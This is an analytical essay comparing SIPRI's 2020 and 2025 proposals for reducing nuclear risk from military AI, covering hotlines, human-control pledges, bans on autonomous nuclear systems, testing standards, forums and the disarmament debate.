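The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* came from discussions between experts from all five NPT nuclear weapon states, held from 2022 to 2024 while the official P5 process was making little progress. The brief proposes regular technical meetings among the five states and a meeting of senior leaders at least every two years. That schedule is sensible, though two years is slow for technology that changes every few months.

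The September 2025 scenario workshop, another informal meeting, was meant to lead to specific measures for reducing risk, but SIPRI does not appear to have published any yet.

Participants in informal talks can explore a bad idea without committing their governments to it, but they also can't promise anything. Experts from authoritarian countries may be reluctant to depart from the official position even in private. The results are also hard to measure. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, five years before Biden and Xi issued their statement on nuclear decisions. The talks may have helped, but the presidents might have reached the same agreement without them.

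### Could AI make nuclear talks worse?

In a 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *The risk of bringing AI discussions into high-level nuclear dialogues*, Lindsay Rand worried that very general discussions of AI would be unproductive and could weaken agreement on reducing nuclear risks. SIPRI's researchers cite her article when they write that AI is already becoming linked to older disputes over nuclear policy.

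The disputes over the timing and scope of the General Assembly's 2025 resolution support her argument, because officials who can't agree on what the subject is are unlikely to agree on rules for it.

However, Rand's concern has weakened somewhat since 2024, because there are few high-level nuclear talks left to disrupt. New START has expired, and the NPT conferences of 2015 and 2022 collapsed over the Middle East and Ukraine, not AI. Her argument is much stronger against broad discussions between leaders than against a narrow technical agreement, such as a standard message about a lost drone.

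In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapon sales to Taiwan. If the new AI channel covered nuclear forces, a similar dispute could also shut it down for all incidents, including civilian ones. Keeping military messages on the defence line would limit the damage.

### The complaint about disarmament

Some non-nuclear-armed states fear that risk reduction will replace disarmament. Diplomats have limited time, and nuclear-armed states could build more warheads while pointing to a new hotline as proof that they are behaving responsibly.

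The European Leadership Network replies that risk reduction can lower the danger immediately while wider negotiations are blocked. That is a fair answer for a year or two, but it becomes less convincing when negotiations stay blocked for decades, because risk reduction is then the whole policy rather than a temporary measure.

There is little historical evidence that hotlines get in the way of disarmament, though. Moscow and Washington signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than two months after agreeing on the 1963 hotline. They agreed to set up their risk-reduction centres in September 1987 and signed a treaty eliminating their ground-based intermediate-range missiles that December. Better relations probably explain both the communication links and the treaties, so the timing doesn't prove that hotlines lead to disarmament.

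SIPRI's March paper suggests doing the preparatory work outside traditional disarmament forums and without calling it "nuclear risk reduction". A new label is unlikely to persuade diplomats who object to the substance. Moving discussion of hotlines to bilateral talks would help more, since two nuclear-armed rivals can set one up without anyone else's approval. Non-nuclear-armed states could then use the NPT and the General Assembly to press for reductions in nuclear weapons.

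## What is new since SIPRI's 2020 recommendations

Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) proposed early versions of many of these ideas in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. They drew on two years of research and workshops, and their contributors came from every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. Lora Saalman and Fei Su worked on both that report and the one of October 2025, and Vincent Boulanin, who led the first, commented on drafts of the second. Su and colleagues cite the 2020 report several times when they describe the risks, but never in their chapter of proposals, so readers have to work out which ideas are new.

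### The diagnosis in 2020

Boulanin and colleagues concentrated on machine learning and on autonomy, meaning a machine's ability to carry out tasks without human input. They expected nuclear-armed states to bring both into their forces slowly, with effects that would differ by region. A strong state that improved its forces with AI might make a weaker rival doubt that it could retaliate, but a weaker state that used AI to close the gap might make the relationship more stable. Fear alone could also do harm, since a government might change its nuclear posture because it expected a rival's research to threaten its missiles one day. The researchers found it hard to imagine AI triggering nuclear use by itself, and thought political tension, poor communication and unclear signals mattered at least as much. In SIPRI's press release for the report, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute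 to nuclear risk*, Boulanin added that nuclear-armed states had not been open about AI in their nuclear forces, so any forecast was speculative.

The 2025 papers repeat most of this diagnosis, but Su and colleagues are more pessimistic about weaker states. They suggest that Japan might develop ways to disrupt an enemy's radars and communications if it began to doubt American protection. China or North Korea could see this as a step towards war.

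### The four recommendations

Boulanin and colleagues sort their recommendations into four types (pp. 140–143; summary on p. x), which governments could pursue one after another or all at once.

The first is to raise awareness. Officials, companies and independent experts should develop a common vocabulary and a realistic understanding of the dangers, through discussions that extend beyond NPT meetings and friendly governments.

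The second is to increase transparency. Each state would publish a national AI strategy, explain how its armed forces intend to use AI, and share information about AI in its plans for nuclear modernization, including the limits it has set.

The third is to solve problems jointly. Nuclear-armed states all need ways to make AI safe and secure, so they could do some of the research together. They could also explore uses of AI that benefit everyone, such as checking compliance with arms control treaties.

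The fourth is to agree on limits, starting with a ban on fully automated nuclear command and control. Boulanin and colleagues add three safeguards: thorough testing of new systems, warning networks that combine different sensors and algorithms, and trained people who check the networks' output.

The fifth chapter of SIPRI's 2020 report contains a longer list of measures, including promises never to use nuclear weapons first and steps to take missiles off high alert. These two measures appear in a chart beside the recommendations but not in their text, so they were peripheral even in 2020.

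### The proposals side by side

In the table, O stands for the October 2025 report and M for the March 2025 paper. Page numbers in the middle column refer to the 2020 report.

| 2025 proposal | 2020 counterpart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human-control pledge by all nine nuclear-armed states and others (O 16) | Duty to keep meaningful human control of the launch decision (135); people interpret warnings (128) | More specific |
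| Ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems (O 18) | Ban on fully automated nuclear command and control (134–135, 141) | New |
| Technical red lines for named systems (M 12) | A list of systems to prohibit or limit (134) | Repeated |
| Rules of conduct based on naval agreements (O 17–18) | Limits on where and for how long autonomous surveillance craft operate (135) | More specific about models, less about rules |
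| Hotlines for AI incidents (O 18–19, M 17) | None; the nearest is a contact point for military AI policy (132) | New |
| Testing standards (TEVV) and red teaming (O 16, M 17) | Thorough testing; joint research on test methods (128, 133) | More specific |
| National declarations on AI in nuclear forces (O 19) | Sharing information on AI in nuclear plans (132, 141) | Repeated |
| Security Council endorsement (O 19) | None | New |
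| REAIM and CEND as the first forums (O 19) | General Assembly's First Committee, alongside regional and bilateral talks (125–127) | New |
| AI to reduce nuclear risk (O 19–20) | AI to verify arms control (133) | Repeated, less precisely |
| Talks between armed forces (M 17) | Military-to-military cooperation (133) | Repeated |
| UN study of the risks that worry states most (O 15) | Awareness-raising (140–141) | More specific |
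| Stricter standards for riskier systems (O 16) | National certification of AI safety (142) | More specific |
| Fail-safe reviews and a shutdown mechanism (O 15–16) | None | New |
| Norm against poisoning safety-critical data (M 17) | Limits on AI-enabled cyberattacks against nuclear command (135) | More specific |
| No use of drones against nuclear infrastructure (O 17) | None | New |
| Export controls (O 17) | None | New |
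| None | No first use of nuclear weapons (130, 142) | Dropped |
| A remark on the risks of launch on warning (O 9) | Lower alert levels (130–131, 142) | Dropped |
| None | No machine learning in nuclear command until reliable tests exist (130) | Dropped |
| None | Early warning kept separate from launch systems (128, 142) | Dropped |
| None | Different sensors, and algorithms trained on different data (129, 143) | Dropped |
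| None | Signals that let underwater systems identify each other (133) | Dropped |

Seven of SIPRI's 17 proposals from 2025 are new, and the other ten can be traced to its 2020 recommendations. Dividing the proposals differently would change the count, but it would be hard to find a division in which most of them are new.

The ban is the most debatable of the new proposals, because Boulanin and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 that international law could prohibit full automation of nuclear command. It was the one technology that seemed to make every workshop participant uncomfortable. They thought it morally wrong and likely to cause a nuclear war by accident. Boulanin and colleagues admitted that verifying a ban would require inspectors to read the code, which no nuclear-armed state was likely to allow, and pointed to the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for a treaty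 without verification.

The ban that Su and colleagues proposed in 2025 applies to weapons, whereas the 2020 proposal applied to command systems. A computer that launched ordinary ballistic missiles without a human order would break the 2020 ban, but it might escape the 2025 one, depending on how states defined an autonomous weapon. A Poseidon torpedo launched on the personal order of Russia's president would not break the 2020 ban. The two bans would work better together than either would alone. A human-control pledge covers some of the gap, but it is only a political promise, whereas Boulanin and colleagues intended a legal prohibition.

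### What changed in the world

Much of what looks new in SIPRI's proposals since 2023 came from governments. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues had to infer the nuclear-armed states' views on human control over a nuclear launch from those states' statements about conventional autonomous weapons. Between 2022 and 2024, several governments put the principle of human control in writing. SIPRI's researchers could then ask other governments to adopt an existing text, and ask those that had written it what it meant.

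Other rows in the table are also new because of later events. REAIM, the EU's AI Act, the technology companies' promises in Seoul and Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers all came after 2020. Su and colleagues deserve credit for noticing how these developments might apply to nuclear forces.

Language models have changed SIPRI's account of the risks more than its recommendations. The 2020 report came out more than two years before chatbots became widely popular, and its recommendations contain nothing specific to them. By 2025, language models had become one of the main worries about decision support, but none of the October proposals is a rule for using them for that purpose. A government deciding whether its staff may ask a chatbot for a list of targets would have to work out the answer from general principles about testing and human control.

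The shortage of data on nuclear crises was already a concern in 2020, when a Russian expert at one of the workshops doubted that anyone could build a system to predict a nuclear attack. War games could supply artificial examples, but these might reflect the programmers' national biases.

Faked video and audio have advanced faster than the 2020 workshops expected. Participants thought it possible but complicated for someone to fake evidence that a chemical attack had killed American soldiers in Syria and so start a public debate about nuclear retaliation. A convincing fake required expertise, data and a well-run campaign to spread it, and Boulanin and colleagues considered it debatable whether armed groups in South Asia could manage this. By May 2025, broadcasters in India and Pakistan were repeating fabricated stories during a real conflict. The 2020 judgement has held up better on escalation,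 because the fakes added to the confusion without leading to nuclear use.

In 2020, SIPRI suggested that states could agree to restrict influence operations that use fakes. Su and colleagues recommend milder measures, namely teaching officials to recognize AI-generated content and studying how it affects escalation. These may be more useful, since an agreement between governments would not stop private users from posting fakes.

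### What the researchers added themselves

The most important advance is trying to work out what human control would mean in each country. Boulanin and colleagues already wanted people to have the final say in interpreting warning data and sole authority to launch. They also knew from the American Patriot accidents in 2003 that a person at the controls could still make a terrible mistake. Su and colleagues start earlier in the process, with the choice of targets and the approval of war plans, and compare how governments organize it.

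In India, for example, only a political council can authorize nuclear use. An executive council provides information for its decisions, and a cabinet committee separately reviews readiness and targeting strategy. AI could influence each of these bodies in a different way, so asking only about "the launch decision" would leave out the executive council and the cabinet committee.

The naval precedents are also a real improvement, though none is recent. The 1972 and 1989 agreements and the 2014 code all existed when Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020, as did the 2013 US–Russian cyber link. Someone could already have proposed adapting them to AI then.

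The proposals have progressed less on the choice of forum. Boulanin and colleagues thought the First Committee was the only UN body likely to achieve anything, because states could reach common understandings there and set up expert groups. It did produce the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, but no nuclear-armed state voted for that text in the General Assembly, so they were too optimistic about common understandings. Su and colleagues propose starting with less formal meetings, which is a sensible response to this problem. But they also name the Conference on Disarmament as a possible venue for a study, although Boulanin and colleagues had already observed that it had achieved no substantial result in two decades.

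### Progress or repetition

SIPRI's work on conventional forces is the best evidence of progress since its 2020 recommendations. Its researchers devoted most of a separate paper to these forces in June 2025, and the October report has a section on them.

The 2020 report had already discussed conventional forces, though the newer work covers them more fully. In one of the 2020 scenarios, a state falls so far behind in conventional weapons, partly because of its enemy's AI, that it turns to nuclear weapons to compensate. Another involves an underwater sensing system operating just outside Russian waters. Su and colleagues cite four official documents to show that governments now take non-nuclear threats into account in their nuclear policies. Two of these, a 2017 French review and the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, were already available in 2020, while North Korea's 2022 nuclear law and Russia's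 2024 doctrine came later.

The newer proposals arguably repeat the 2020 recommendations most clearly on definitions. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues made a shared vocabulary a prerequisite for everything else. Five years later, Su and colleagues were still asking governments to explain what they meant by human control. The emphasis on pragmatism isn't new either. Boulanin and colleagues had already called for "political pragmatism" and a step-by-step approach, because relations between the nuclear-armed states were getting much worse.

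Relations then deteriorated further, and New START, which Russia and the United States could still extend in 2020, has expired. Governments will find it harder to agree to the same modest request when they have fewer inspections and meetings and less practice in cooperating. It is reasonable for SIPRI to repeat a good idea that nobody has acted on. The SIPRI paper of March 2025 also explains the general obstacles well, but it doesn't return to the earlier list to examine why governments had ignored particular recommendations, which would have been useful after five years.

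### Precision, actors, deadlines and concessions

The 2025 proposals are more precise than the 2020 report about diplomacy but less precise about technical measures. Officials could start drafting from the 1972 naval agreement, which the proposals use as a model. The 2020 report recommends training two algorithms that do the same job on different data sets. It also calls for trials that measure how well operators understand a situation, and suggests monitoring their physical reactions. The March paper adds red teaming, which is valuable, but the October report mostly asks for "thorough" testing without describing the tests.

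Boulanin and colleagues were also somewhat better at naming who should act. Their chart divides responsibility among scientists, companies, armed forces and policymakers, with a separate column for policymakers in nuclear-armed states. Su and colleagues usually write that "states" could do something, although they single out India and Pakistan for a hotline and refer to the US-led declaration. Neither report identifies a government that should act first.

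Neither report sets deadlines, though Su and colleagues use phrases such as "near term" and "short-to-medium term", which suggest an order. A recommendation that anyone could check might be for each nuclear-armed state to name, by the end of 2028, the office that approves AI for its nuclear forces. The closest equivalent in 2020 was the advice to keep machine learning out of nuclear command until reliable ways of testing it existed, which set a condition but no date.

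SIPRI's 2020 recommendations asked nuclear-armed states to give up more than its 2025 proposals do. They included a promise of no first use, which would change American and Russian strategy, and lower alert levels, which would change their forces' daily operations. The most demanding proposal in 2025 is the weapons ban, which would be a major concession for Russia if it covered Poseidon but might require most of the other nuclear-armed states to give up nothing. The 2025 proposals are probably less demanding because of the March paper's judgement that nuclear-armed states would not accept demands like those of 2020 for now.

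### Where the 2020 report went further

No first use and lower alert levels have an advantage over rules about software because they do not depend on knowing what the software does. Boulanin and colleagues thought a no-first-use policy in every nuclear-armed state would be one of the most effective ways to prevent escalation. Only China and India had one, and some Russian and American workshop participants disagreed that it would help. A no-first-use policy would also do little about false alarms, since a government that wrongly believed it was under attack could call its launch retaliation.

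Lower alert levels would help more with false alarms. Boulanin and colleagues estimated that China, India and Pakistan, which reportedly stored their warheads apart from their missiles, would each need at least a few days to launch. The main objection is that in a crisis both sides might race to put their missiles back on alert, and each might interpret the other's preparations as an attack.

The 2020 report called this step unrealistic, and it is no more likely now. Su and colleagues observe that states seem more attached to launch on warning than before, but hope that the risk of acting on AI-generated warnings might provide an opening for talks. They would have done well to restore the older proposal there, at least as a long-term aim.

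Leaving out the requirement for different sensors and algorithms is harder to understand, because a state could meet that requirement without a treaty or a concession to a rival. A second warning system helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, and training the two on different data can make that more likely. Keeping warning systems separate from launch systems, with a person as the only link, is just as practical.

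The advice to wait for reliable tests was stricter, and perhaps too strict for some uses. No feasible number of realistic trials could prove warning software safe enough, so a pause on such software might never end. A defence ministry eager to install it could also simply declare its tests reliable. But the rule would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to add machine learning, and a government could adopt it immediately without consulting anyone.

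Underwater identification was a minor proposal, and Boulanin and colleagues doubted that states would develop it together. It would still have helped in the earlier example of the stray drone, whose owner the submarine's crew could not identify. If drones broadcast a coded identity in peacetime, the crew could find out who owned one without replying and revealing their own position. A navy that was hunting submarines would switch the signal off, so crews would have reason to suspect a silent drone.
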